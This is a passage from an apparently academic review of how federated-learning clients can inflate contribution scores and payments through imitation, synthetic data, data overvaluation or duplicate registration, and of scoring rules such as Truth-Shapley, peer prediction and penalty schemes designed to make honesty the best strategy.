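| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 5 | 10.7% | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 6 | 9.3% | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 7 | 9.5% | 75.7% | 77.7% |
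| SVHN, VGG16 | 6 | 12.6% | 83.5% | 81.1% |

The attacker rose in all nine tests, and its best result was a jump from tenth place to second on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. In five of the tests, it still got less than an equal share of the score. Such a share would be a large gain for a client that had been due almost nothing, but it is much less than ACE gained under RFFL.

Ordinary free riding earned little in the same tests. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a free rider reached only eighth place, and the model's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 70.6%, probably because it was trained without the client's real data.

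The synthetic attack succeeds partly because its update points in the general direction of training. In a separate comparison, a last-placed client that only matched its update to the reference rose to seventh place with 10.5% of the score. The full attack raised it to fourth with 16.3%. Making more synthetic images raised the score further. Attackers that already ranked near the top gained little, as with ACE.

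The attack also shifted payments between honest clients. Most lost some of their share, but a few lost nothing or gained slightly, because each client's score depends on which other clients' updates the server tests alongside its own.

The attacker's share and rank also rose when Gao and colleagues used leave-one-out scores on CIFAR-10. Under FedSV, the attack worked in federations of 7 to 15 clients.

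### How far to trust the synthetic-data results

Gao and colleagues describe the attack as preserving accuracy, but their results support this only in part. Accuracy fell in six of the nine tests, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and rose in the other three, by up to 7.1. A fall of four points might be detectable by comparison with an honest run, but the server usually doesn't have one. The tables also don't show how much results vary between runs, which matters because Shapley-based scores can change considerably by chance.

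One of the starting scores is also puzzling. Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest client's score from everyone's before calculating shares, so the client in last place should get zero. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, they report a 5.5% share for the last-placed client before the attack. The change in rank is therefore safer to rely on than the change in share.

The only defence tested was a trimming rule that drops updates far from the rest. It caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing. This agrees with the ACE results, but it does not show how well clipping, FLTrust or a free-rider detector would work.

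More seriously, the paper describes the reference direction in two incompatible ways. In the threat model, the attacker uses the difference between the last two shared models, which every client can see. In the description of the algorithm, the reference is the median of the honest clients' updates, which a client can't see. The algorithm also checks the attacker's update against the honest clients' updates before sending it. If the experiments used this private information, they overstate what a real client could do. The paper doesn't make clear whether they did, though the code might.

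Not all of this is clearly cheating. The generator has learned from images similar to those in the task, so it may bring the federation something new, whereas ACE only reuses what others have sent. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.2% with the attacker's update, and a score that measures how much a client helps the model should arguably rise too. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise found that inflating one's own score often reduced the model's loss. There is a much stronger case for calling it an attack on Fashion-MNIST with the same network, where the attacker climbed three places while accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

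## Why protection against poisoning does not carry over to scores

Most of the defences that missed ACE worked as designed, by checking for updates far from the rest, but many contribution scores increase a client's payment for being close to the rest.

### The same closeness passes the filter and earns the money

In an example with five clients and a two-parameter model, four clients train honestly and send (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The fifth doesn't train, but correctly guesses the average of the other four and sends (1, 0), so the combined update is also (1, 0).

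A filter that removes the update furthest from the average will drop an honest update, either (1, 1) or (1, −1). FoolsGold, which looks for updates that are too alike, does no better, because the most similar pairs are honest. For example, (1, 0.5) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.95, while the imitator's highest similarity is 0.89. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without the imitator shows no difference, because the honest updates already average to (1, 0).

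Now suppose (1, 0) is the best possible update. The server values a group of clients at 1 minus the squared distance between their average update and (1, 0), and an empty group at 0. The table shows how three scores would divide the money.

| Client's update | Cosine similarity to the combined update | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the imitator | 23.8% | 32.3% | 0% |
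| (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), each | 21.3% | 26.1% | 10% |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1), each | 16.8% | 7.7% | 40% |

The imitator earns the most under the first two scores, although the model would be the same without it. The Shapley value rewards it for helping small groups, whose updates would otherwise be lopsided. But the imitator could make its guess only because the other clients had trained.

A filter accepts updates near the majority, and an accuracy check accepts any update that does not harm the model. Payments based on similarity reward updates for being near the majority, so a client that imitates the consensus can pass both checks and get paid for it.

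ACE also raised leave-one-out scores, even though leave-one-out pays nothing to a client that imitates the average update perfectly. A real imitator doesn't match the average exactly, and a client whose honest update would have scored below zero gains by submitting one that adds nothing.

*Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in protecting group fairness. A malicious bank can train a credit model that treats two groups very unequally but is about as accurate as the other clients' models, so defences that check accuracy don't detect it. *Fairis* instead measures each model's unfairness, F, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives each client a weight proportional to η − F, where η is slightly above 1. With η = 1.01, two clients at F = 0.22 and an attacker at 0.85, the attacker's weight is 9%, compared with a third under equal weighting.

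However, clients calculate F themselves, and the proofs assume they report it honestly. If the attacker reports 0.22, it gets its third back, so even the right measure helps only if the attacker can't choose its value.

### Changing the aggregation rule changes the scores

A federation might still protect its model with a robust rule and calculate the scores separately. But most scores depend on the combined model, so the rule affects them even when every client is honest.

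Pejo and colleagues tested this by training a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 with five clients, repeating each experiment ten times. They compared FedAvg with Krum, Zeno, FedProx and FedNova, which corrects for clients that do different amounts of local training. They scored the clients with ADP, the cosine score, and GTG-Shapley.

When data was divided very unevenly, FedProx and FedNova changed no client's average ADP score by more than 0.001. Some of these changes were statistically significant, but only because ADP hardly varies between runs. GTG-Shapley scores changed more, but none of their changes in this test was significant.

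In another test, the data was IID and one of the five clients trained on flipped labels. The table shows each client's share of the total score and the standard deviation of the attacker's GTG score.

| Rule | ADP, honest clients | ADP, attacker | GTG, honest clients | GTG, attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 20.3% | 18.8% | 19.1–22.2% | 19.2% ± 4.1 |
| Krum | 20.0–21.1% | 17.3% | 19.4–20.7% | 19.8% ± 3.8 |
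| Zeno | 20.6–20.8% | 17.2% | 18.6–20.9% | 21.0% ± 3.9 |

Pejo and colleagues report that GTG-Shapley sometimes gave the attacker a higher score under Krum or Zeno than under FedAvg. They attribute this to the rules suppressing the attacker's update so well that it no longer looks harmful. This could happen because a client whose update the server always discards adds nothing to any group, so it would score zero when it might otherwise have scored below zero.

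The results don't establish that this happened, though. The attacker's score rose from 0.192 to 0.198 under Krum and 0.210 under Zeno, with standard deviations of about 0.04. With ten runs per rule, the larger increase is only about one standard error, and the paper's test found no significant difference. Reliably detecting an increase of that size would take roughly 80 runs per rule. Under ADP, both robust rules lowered the attacker's score.

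The table does support a different criticism of GTG-Shapley, that it couldn't distinguish the attacker from the honest clients under any of the rules. ADP could, and it also gave the lowest score to an attacker that reversed its gradients. This is expected, because a similarity score measures much the same thing as an outlier filter, so it detects crude poisoners well but imitators poorly.

Robust rules can also make scores less predictable. When the clients had different amounts of label noise, the standard deviation of GTG scores reached 10 percentage points under Zeno, compared with at most 5.7 under FedAvg. A client expecting €2 million from a €10 million budget could easily receive €1 million more or less. The results for Krum need some caution because Pejo and colleagues tuned it for two attackers among five clients, while Krum's proof covers only one.

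Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, ran a much larger test, with more than 20,000 training runs under eight aggregation rules. All the clients were honest. Runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had three clients, and runs on the other two datasets had five. Because the clients differed mainly in how much data they had, the researchers treated each client's share of the data as its true contribution.

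The table shows the error, in percentage points and averaged over runs, for the client whose score was furthest from its share of the data. These figures are for very uneven datasets and two passes over the data per round.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 12.6 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Median | 12.8 | 5.8 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 12.6 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
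| Krum | 35.8 | 51.0 | 16.2 | 17.7 |

The median and trimmed mean did about as well as FedAvg, but Krum did much worse, probably because it uses only one client's update per round. On CIFAR-100, equal payments would have matched the clients' shares of the data more closely than payments based on Shapley scores under Krum.

Geimer and colleagues compared the rules and found that switching between them could change a client's payment by up to 50% of the total reward. Some of that change is probably due to chance, since Shapley scores vary between runs anyway. But clients that know the rule affects their pay may struggle to agree on one.

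### What honest clients with rare data can lose

Honest clients with unusual data are more likely than most to be harmed by a robust rule. This concern is justified for rules that favour the majority. However, *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) goes too far in calling distance-based defences inapplicable to non-IID data, especially as the survey includes FoolsGold, which works best when honest clients differ.

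Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on medical data that kept its real division among four to six hospitals or regions. With equal weights, the median, the trimmed mean and two similar rules gave the least influence to whichever participant sent the most unusual updates. In the heart disease data, this was a Swiss hospital, the smallest participant, with 6% of the patients. In the breast cancer and skin lesion data, larger participants tended to have less influence (correlations of −0.35 to −0.77).

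Weighting hospitals by size creates a different problem when one holds most of the data. One centre held 53.4% of the skin images, so the weighted median always equalled that centre's value for every parameter, and the other five centres had no influence. If scores were based on similarity to the combined update, the dominant centre would get the maximum score of 1.

Malkani measured influence on the model, not payments, but losing influence can also reduce a client's payment. Suppose five hospitals share €10 million in proportion to their total scores, and each earns the same score for every update the server accepts. The server accepts every update from four of the hospitals but only 34% of those from the fifth, the rate for the least typical sites in the oilfield simulation. The fifth hospital gets about €780,000, instead of the €2 million it would get if the server accepted all its updates.

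The other hospitals may lose as well, because the model does not benefit from the fifth hospital's data. When Malkani left out the largest participant entirely, without any attack, accuracy fell by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points on the skin images and by 15.0 to 19.1 points on the heart data.

Clients with rare data can be underpaid even if the server accepts every update. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, studied clients they call Mavericks, which hold all or most of the examples of some class. They simulated 50 clients, of which the server picked five per round, and gave one client every example of one class. That client's Shapley score was below average early in training and only about average later, although it had far more data than the others. When there were two or three Mavericks, their scores were close to average from the start.

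The early scores are low probably because an update trained on a single class pushes the model to predict that class too often, which helps with that class but hurts the others. Huang and colleagues also argue theoretically that leave-one-out scores and Shapley values both start low for such clients, though several steps of the argument rely on what is likely to happen rather than on strict proof.

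Whether this is unfair depends on the standard. Huang and colleagues consider a score fair if a client's share of the total score matches its share of the data, but that standard would also reward a client for holding 10,000 copies of one photo. They found that including a Maverick in every round made the model worse in the long run, so a modest score for some of its updates may be accurate. The objection to using Shapley scores to select clients is stronger. A server that did this rarely picked the Maverick early on, when its data would have helped most. The server needed about 100 rounds to approach its best accuracy, while a method that favoured unusual clients early did so almost immediately.

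One remedy is to score each class separately. Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, calculate a client's Shapley value for every class and give more weight to classes on which the model does badly. The weight of class c is

βc = exp((1 − accuracy on c) / T) / Σ exp((1 − accuracy on each class) / T)

where a smaller T puts more emphasis on difficult classes.

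Suppose the model is 90% accurate on nine common diseases and 30% accurate on a rare one. A specialist hospital's update raises accuracy on the rare disease by 50 percentage points but lowers it by four points on each common disease. An ordinary hospital's update adds two points on each common disease and nothing on the rare one. If all ten diseases count equally, the specialist's update raises average accuracy by 1.4 points and the ordinary hospital's by 1.8. With T = 0.25, the rare disease gets 55% of the weight, so the specialist scores 25.7 and the ordinary hospital 0.9.

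In tests on handwritten digits, this method paid Mavericks more and made better use of their data. But such a large bonus also encourages cheating. Yang and colleagues warn that attackers could pretend to be Mavericks and that real Mavericks could exploit the system. Attackers could, for example, use the synthetic images of Gao and colleagues. A real Maverick might hold back some of its data, since its class keeps a high weight only while the model performs poorly on that class. The method also requires the server to have validation examples of the rare class.

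### Attacks by a client that can see everything

ACE's attacker sees only the shared model. Pejo and colleagues designed two attacks for a client that also has the server's validation data and can see the honest clients' updates before sending its own. They suggest that such a client might run the server itself, while the other clients could verify only the scoring, or might intercept updates with a network provider's help. Ordinary encryption should prevent interception, but in a small consortium one of the members may well run the server.

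In the first attack, Self Improvement, the client starts with an update and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction raises its own score. The attack needed the entire validation set, and memory limits restricted the test to Adult, the income dataset. The five clients trained a small network with FedAvg.

With IID data, the attacker's GTG score rose by an average of 160% when it attacked in the second round, 103% in the third and 76% in the fourth. When it attacked in all three, its score rose by 236%. If five clients started with equal scores and the other four scores stayed the same, that would raise the attacker's payment from 20% of the budget to 46%. With non-IID data, attacking in all three rounds raised the score by only 39%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Leave-one-out scores rose by thousands of per cent, but mainly because they had been close to zero. All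 but one of the increases in the study were statistically significant.

Pejo and colleagues didn't test this attack against Krum or Zeno. They argue, partly from the ACE results, that defences designed to find harmful updates would miss it. They may be right about accuracy checks, but the argument is weaker for distance filters and clipping, because ACE's updates are meant to look like the average, while Self Improvement doesn't limit how long or unusual an update can be.

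The second attack, Targeted Decrease, lowers a rival's score. The attacker looks for the update that reduces the rival's score most while keeping the squared change in the shared model's loss below 0.005. The attack needed only 1% to 3% of the validation set. On non-IID Fashion-MNIST, attacking in three rounds reduced the rival's GTG score by an average of 36%. On Adult with IID data, the average change was under 2%.

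The attack works better on non-IID data because an update can more easily harm one client whose data is distinctive. The hospital with the rare disease is therefore an easy target, and filters are also likely to reject its updates.

The argument about imitation does not apply to this attack, because lowering a rival's score tends to undo the rival's help to the model. The limit on damage allows the loss to change by up to 0.07 in each round, or 0.7 over ten rounds. When the attack continued for many rounds, the loss grew out of control, which ordinary monitoring would reveal. The server would still have to work out who was responsible, and it might miss an attack confined to one or two rounds.

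The attacker also has little to gain financially. In every case, its own score fell by more than the rival's, while other clients' scores often rose under GTG-Shapley. The attack makes sense mainly for a company that wants to hurt a competitor and is willing to accept a loss of its own.

### Is it cheating if the model improves?

It is harder to say whether Self Improvement is malicious, because it tends to lower the shared model's loss. Pejo and colleagues call it an attack on the fairness of the rewards, but they also write that a client which provides better updates by the agreed measure "does deserve the elevated score". Xu and colleagues see ACE as plainly malicious. It takes money from the other clients, and banks with good data may leave if a bank with poor data can earn more than they do.

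The disagreement is partly about what the federation is paying for. *An Exploratory Analysis on Users’ Contributions in Federated Learning* (Huang, Bouchenak and colleagues, 2020) separates measuring contribution from deciding what reward each score earns. Its definition requires only that a higher score never earns a smaller reward, and leaves open what the score should measure, which could be results, data or effort.

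If the federation pays for results, it shouldn't matter how a client produced a good update. Training on purchased data, using a clever optimiser and generating synthetic images are all legitimate. But the update must be a real improvement, and Self Improvement may not produce one. The attacker fits its update to the examples the server uses to score it, so some of the gain may disappear on new data. A server could check this by scoring updates on examples that no client has seen. A client whose update still scored well would have a good claim to payment.

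A client using ACE has a weaker claim to payment even under this kind of contract. The attack often made the model more accurate, but only compared with honest training on the client's poor data. Xu and colleagues would have to compare the attacked model with one trained without that client to find out whether the client had earned anything. In the example with five clients, that difference was zero.

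The members also have to agree on which results count. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* scored clients separately on their contribution to the model's accuracy, its fairness between groups, its tolerance of random noise and its resistance to inputs designed to fool it. The four sets of scores were largely unrelated, and clients that helped accuracy sometimes made the model worse in other ways. If the members score only accuracy, a bank could therefore raise its score while making the model less fair.

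If the federation pays for data, ACE is fraud, because the client collects money for data it never used. Self Improvement is also fraud, because the client sells the server's own validation data back to it. Synthetic images are a borderline case, so the contract would need to say whether they are allowed. Enforcement is difficult because the server can't see the data.

Paying for effort would again change which clients deserve pay. A client using ACE would not qualify, because ACE takes almost no computation. A client carrying out Self Improvement may do plenty of computation, though not the training it agreed to do. An honest client with worthless data would deserve full pay, which is reasonable if the aim is to cover clients' costs but not if it is to attract good data. The server would also need evidence that clients had trained, such as the records that Nakamura's free-rider detector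 uses, and clients could try to fake those too.

Many federations would probably want some mixture of the three. If a contract bases payment on "contribution" without defining the term, a bank whose odd updates are noticed can argue that its score was its contribution.

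## Scoring rules meant to make honesty the best strategy

A federation doesn't have to catch every cheat if clients can't profit from cheating. Researchers call a scoring rule truthful if honest participation is a client's best strategy, given stated assumptions. These assumptions limit each proof to some ways of cheating. Most proofs concern clients that lie about their data, while an attack like ACE forges an update without using any data.

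### Using different data in each test

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies servers that score data by retraining the model on subsets of it. The server scores each block of data, such as a company's records from one region, and adds up the scores of each client's blocks. Each time it retrains the model, it tells the clients which blocks to use. It can't see the data, so a client can secretly use something else.

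The trick is easiest to see with leave-one-out scores. To score one of a client's blocks, the server retrains the model without it. The client still takes part in the retraining with its other blocks, and it can spoil them so that the retrained model performs poorly. This makes the missing block look more valuable than it is. The client can do the same when the server scores each of its other blocks. The finished model doesn't suffer, because the federation trained it before the scoring began.

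The same attack works on many linear scores, including the Shapley value. A score is linear if adding two performance measures adds the scores. Let v(S) be the performance of a model trained on the set of blocks S. Any list of such values is a sum of simple lists, each of which gives 1 to a single set and 0 to all the others. If βᵢ(S) is the score that client i would get from the simple list for S, then linearity gives

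score of i = Σ βᵢ(S) × v(S), summed over all sets of blocks S

A client therefore gains by using good data when βᵢ(S) is positive and by using bad data when it is negative. For the Shapley value, βᵢ(S) is positive when the client holds a larger share of the blocks in S than of all the blocks, and negative when it holds a smaller share.

Suppose client A has two blocks, a₁ and a₂, and client B has one block, b. All three blocks are equally useful.

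| Blocks the server asks for | Weight in A's score | Value, A honest | Value, A cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ alone, or a₂ alone | 1/6 each | 30 | 45 |
| b alone | −1/3 | 30 | 30 |
| a₁ and a₂ | 1/3 | 45 | 45 |
| a₁ and b, or a₂ and b | −1/6 each | 45 | 15 |
| All three | 2/3 | 60 | 60 |

When the server asks for only one of A's blocks, A uses both. When it asks for one of them together with b, A spoils its data. This raises A's score from 40 to 55 and lowers B's from 20 to 5, so A's share of the money rises from 67% to 92%.

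Zheng and colleagues tested the attack in 90 runs with three clients and a randomly chosen attacker. In the first setting, three rental companies held apartment listings from different parts of the United States, as in ordinary federated learning. In the second, three companies held different facts about the same bank customers. In the third, medical institutions had different patients and ran partly different tests. The table shows how much the attacker's score rose. The Banzhaf value gives all groups equal weight when averaging a block's contribution, and Beta Shapley adjusts the weight given to groups of each size.

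| Score | Different records | Different features | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Banzhaf value | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The largest gain, a rise of 53,265%, multiplied an honest score of only about 0.004 by about 530. Zheng and colleagues describe this gain as four orders of magnitude, which is true only of the percentage. The gains in Shapley value are more worrying because the other clients lose exactly what the attacker gains. In the third setting, the other clients' combined score fell below zero.

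The attack also led the server to choose worse data. When the server trained the rental model on the two blocks with the highest Shapley values, accuracy was 89.9% with honest scores and 83.5% with manipulated ones.

### Truth-Shapley

Zheng and colleagues work out which linear scores are safe. A client's score must ignore every set that contains some but not all of the client's data. A set that contains all of the client's data must not count against the client or in favour of the others. The client can then influence its score only through its full dataset, and can raise the score only by making that dataset more useful.

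Their own rule, Truth-Shapley, meets this condition in two steps. It first calculates an ordinary Shapley value for each client, treating the client's whole dataset as one unit. It then divides that value among the client's blocks with a second Shapley calculation, in which a set of blocks is worth what the client would have scored by contributing only those blocks.

In the example, A's whole dataset is worth 45, B's is worth 30 and the two together are worth 60. A's score is therefore

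½ × 45 + ½ × (60 − 30) = 37.5

and B's is 22.5. A can still change the model trained on its data alone, but a worse model would lower A's score.

Truth-Shapley is linear, and its scores add up to the value of the full model. Equivalent clients get equal scores, as do equivalent blocks that belong to the same client. A client whose data adds the same amount to every group gets that amount, and a similar rule applies to blocks within a client. Zheng and colleagues prove that no other score has all these properties. But equivalent blocks can get different scores if they belong to different clients. In the example, b gets 22.5 while a₁ and a₂ get 18.75 each.

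Truth-Shapley also requires less computation. With three clients and four blocks each, computing the exact Shapley value of every block requires models for 4,096 sets of blocks. Truth-Shapley needs fewer than 200, though the number still grows exponentially.

The zeros in the last row of the table are weaker evidence than they appear, because the simulated attacker changed its data only where the formula rewarded it for doing so, and Truth-Shapley never does. The tests therefore confirm the algebra but don't try any other attack. Truth-Shapley selected data reasonably well. With the six best blocks, the rental model reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the honest Shapley value and 94.1% for the honest Banzhaf value. The theorem protects only a client's total, so a client that cares which of its blocks the server selects could still distort how that total is divided among them.

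If a federation never splits its clients' datasets, Truth-Shapley is the same as each client's Shapley value. Such a federation gets the guarantee without extra work, but still depends on the main assumption that each client believes its real data will produce the best model. A client with poor data may reasonably believe otherwise.

The theorem also assumes that each client acts alone. If a₁ and a₂ belonged to two colluding companies, Truth-Shapley would score them separately, and the pair could again raise its joint score from 40 to 55. A single company could do the same by registering its two blocks under different names.

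### Registering twice

A company can increase its payment without spoiling its data by registering under two names. In the earlier example, A and B have similar data, C has unusual data, and the full model is worth 70. If A registers a second time with the same dataset, the copy adds nothing to any group that already includes A, but it gives A another chance to join before B.

| | A's total | B | C |
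|---|---|---|---|
| A registers once | 26.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| A registers twice | 31.7 | 20.8 | 17.5 |

If the clients share €7 million, A's payment rises from €2.67 million to €3.17 million, and B's falls by the same €0.5 million. With many copies, one of them almost always joins first, so A's total approaches 40, the value of its data alone.

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, propose reducing the payment for any dataset that resembles others:

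payment = Shapley value × e^(−λ × total similarity to the other datasets)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 (identical). With λ = ln 2, each exact copy halves the payment. If the server gives every other pair in the example a similarity of 0, A's two identities now get 15.8 in total, less than the 26.7 A would get by registering once. Agarwal and colleagues prove that participants can't gain from exact copying at this setting, apart from a small error that arises because the server estimates the Shapley values by sampling.

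The drawback is that some of the revenue is never paid out. Suppose two honest sellers happen to have identical data. Each gets 1/4 of the revenue, and nobody gets the other half. If one of them then registers a copy of its data, its total falls from 1/4 to 1/6, but the other seller's falls from 1/4 to 1/12. A company might accept that loss to hurt a competitor.

Paying out the remainder would undo the protection. In this case, the copier would get two-thirds of the revenue, the same as without any penalty. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable if sellers are anonymous. A rule that pays the same for identical datasets and pays out all the revenue must give two identical datasets half each, and three a third each. A seller who owns one of two identical datasets can therefore raise its share from a half to two-thirds by submitting a copy.

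*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, a 2019 paper on a rival design, describes the similarity penalty as a heuristic. The guarantee covers only exact copies, so a seller might escape the penalty by altering its copies enough that they look different.

Another approach changes how much each group counts. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) shows that the Banzhaf value and a version of the Shapley value with reduced weights both resist copying. In the example, A's total Banzhaf value is 27.5 whether it registers once or twice, so A gains nothing from the copy if the federation pays a fixed price per point. If the federation instead divides a fixed budget in proportion to the scores, A's share still rises from 38% to 42%, because the copy lowers B's score.

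Verifying identities is a more direct solution, and ten companies that sign a contract together can do it easily. But it doesn't stop two of them from secretly sharing one dataset, which affects the scores in the same way as one company registering twice.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays a client when its report agrees with other clients' reports more than chance would explain, so unlike all these rules, it doesn't need a test of the model's performance.

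Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, use this idea to buy datasets without a test set. The buyer starts with several possible explanations, θ, and a probability for each. Every dataset changes these probabilities. The score compares one provider's conclusions with those from everyone else's data:

score = log Σ [ p(θ | own data) × p(θ | others' data) / p(θ) ], summed over θ

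The average score equals the mutual information between the two datasets, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Manipulating a dataset can't add information about other people's data, so honesty gives the highest expected score if the others are honest.

Suppose two explanations are equally likely at first, and a client's data makes one of them 80% likely. The other clients' data will also make one of them 80% likely, and that one will be correct 80% of the time. The chance that both sets of data favour the same explanation is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

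| What the client submits | Score if the others agree | Score if they disagree | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its real data | 0.31 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| Its real data twice | 0.42 | −0.75 | 0.05 |
| Data with the labels reversed | −0.45 | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Data that supports neither explanation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Submitting the data twice makes it look like stronger evidence than it is. That brings a higher score when the others agree, but the loss when they disagree is larger.

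To keep payments from being negative or exceeding the budget, Chen and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest possible score earns nothing and the highest earns an equal share of the budget. This reduces the relative advantage of being honest over having no data. If the extremes in the example were −0.75 and 0.42, an honest client would expect 70% of the maximum payment, and a client with worthless data would get 64%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone with only fake data can still earn money, and can earn more by opening several accounts. Their proof assumes that the buyer can verify identities.

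In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) replace the other clients' data with a hidden validation set. They calculate this score for every group of clients and use the results to compute Shapley values. A client with more valuable data then earns more, which Chen and colleagues couldn't guarantee. Honesty is again an equilibrium if the others are honest, everyone agrees on the statistical model, and each client submits only one dataset.

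The experiments had three clients and covered tasks such as predicting heart disease. One client tried withholding half its data, submitting its data three times, adding noise to the labels or the inputs, and adding mislabelled synthetic examples. Honesty gave the highest average Shapley value in every task. But when the researchers added a lot of noise to the validation labels, a client could score higher by submitting half its data or noisy data.

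The guarantee also depends on how the federation turns scores into money. Sim and colleagues can prove that honesty is the best strategy if the price per point is fixed in advance, but not if it depends on the scores. Their proof therefore doesn't cover the common rule of dividing a budget in proportion to scores. A cap on payments also weakens the guarantee. In one test, submitting the data three times earned the same capped payment as submitting it honestly.

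If there is no validation set, Sim and colleagues test each client's data on examples set aside by the others. A client that tampers with the examples it sets aside can lower its rivals' payments but can't raise its own. In their tests, mislabelled synthetic examples from one client reduced the other clients' rewards.

### Peer prediction with model updates

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* adapts peer prediction to updates. Its method, KFCA, looks only at whether each client wants to raise or lower each parameter. It compares two clients and calculates

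payment = (1 if their signs match on one parameter) − (1 if the first client's sign on a second parameter matches the other's on a third)

The second term removes agreement due to chance. A client that always sends a plus earns nothing on average, because its signs match equally often in both terms.

Suppose that plus and minus are equally common and that each honest client gets 70% of the signs right. Two honest clients agree on 58% of parameters, compared with 50% by chance, so each earns 0.08 per parameter. A client that reverses all its signs earns −0.08.

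An older rule, Correlated Agreement, would pay the full reward to a client that reverses every sign. The rule meets a weaker standard called informed truthfulness, which *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2026) defines. Under this standard, no strategy earns more than honesty, but another strategy can earn as much if it uses the client's real information, as reversing every sign does. In an experiment with one such client, the model got worse and Correlated Agreement paid the client its full reward, but KFCA paid it less.

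KFCA needs an honest majority, because if everyone reversed their signs, they would agree as often as before. Smaller groups can also profit by copying one another. Suppose two of ten clients send the same update and the server pairs clients at random. When the two are paired with each other, they always match, and each earns 0.5 per parameter. Averaged over all possible pairings, each earns 0.127 instead of 0.08, although only one of them has trained. KFCA's proof doesn't cover this, because it assumes that each client bases its report on its own signal.

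### Penalties for competitors

Competing companies may also cheat because each benefits if its rivals' models are worse. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) models clients that want an accurate result for themselves and an inaccurate one for everyone else. A client can add random noise to its update and later subtract its own noise from the average. Without penalties, some clients always gain by adding more noise, so no outcome with a finite amount of noise is stable.

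Dorner and colleagues' remedy is to charge each client C times the squared distance between its update and the average, and share that money equally among the other clients. Take five clients, one of which adds noise with an average squared size of 25:

1. The average contains a fifth of the noise, so the rivals' squared error rises by 25/5² = 1. This is the cheat's gain.
2. The cheat's update moves away from the average by four-fifths of the noise, so its charge rises by 16C.
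3. The average also moves away from each rival's update, which raises each rival's charge by C. The cheat's share of this money is C in total.

The client that adds noise gains 1 and pays a net 15C, so cheating is unprofitable if C is greater than 1/15. With N clients, C must be greater than 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/80 for ten clients. If everyone is honest, each client's expected net payment is zero.

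Dorner and colleagues tested this on FEMNIST, with three writers per round and a third of all writers adding noise. They gave clients an extreme motive to add noise by rewarding them when the model's loss rose. Clients gained from adding noise when there were no penalties, but a large enough penalty made it best to add almost none. Even at the highest penalty tested, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 on average, while the largest amount of noise brought a gain of 0.042. Using the median instead of the average didn't remove the incentive to add noise, because clients could do as much damage by adding more of it.

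An honest client with very unusual data can still pay a lot. In the earlier example with updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −10, the client that sent −10 would pay a net 7.4 at C = 0.1, even if it were the hospital with the rare disease. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that clients can't tell in advance whether their data is unusual. A hospital usually can, and Dorner and colleagues warn that clients who know their data is unusual may decide not to join.

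If clients can't pay each other, the server can send a noisier result to clients whose updates look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues corrected their theorem about this version after an attempt to formalise it in the proof checker Lean, using a language model, revealed a missing assumption. The noise doesn't affect a client that ignores the server's result and relies only on its own data, so such a client can sabotage the others without limit. The corrected theorem covers only clients that put at least some weight on the shared result.

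Collusion weakens the penalty because a group can move the average towards itself. If one client in ten shifts its update by a distance d, it pays a net 0.80Cd². If four clients make the same shift, each pays only 0.13Cd², and together they move the average four times as far. Dorner and colleagues expect the penalty to withstand collusion by small groups but don't prove it.

### Honest data and honest updates

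In the designs by Chen, Sim and Agarwal and their colleagues, clients hand over their data and someone else trains the model, so clients have no update to forge. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), clients report their data distributions, and these reports are not model updates either. The payments make it best for each client to report truthfully, whatever the others do. This is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium, where honesty need only be best if the others are honest too, but a client could still describe its data truthfully and then send a fake update.

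Zheng and colleagues argue that Truth-Shapley would also deter clients from tampering with training. Here they replace the assumption about honest data with one that each client believes following the training algorithm gives the best model. ACE is a good reason to doubt the new assumption, because its predicted updates often made the model more accurate than honest training on the attacker's poor data did.

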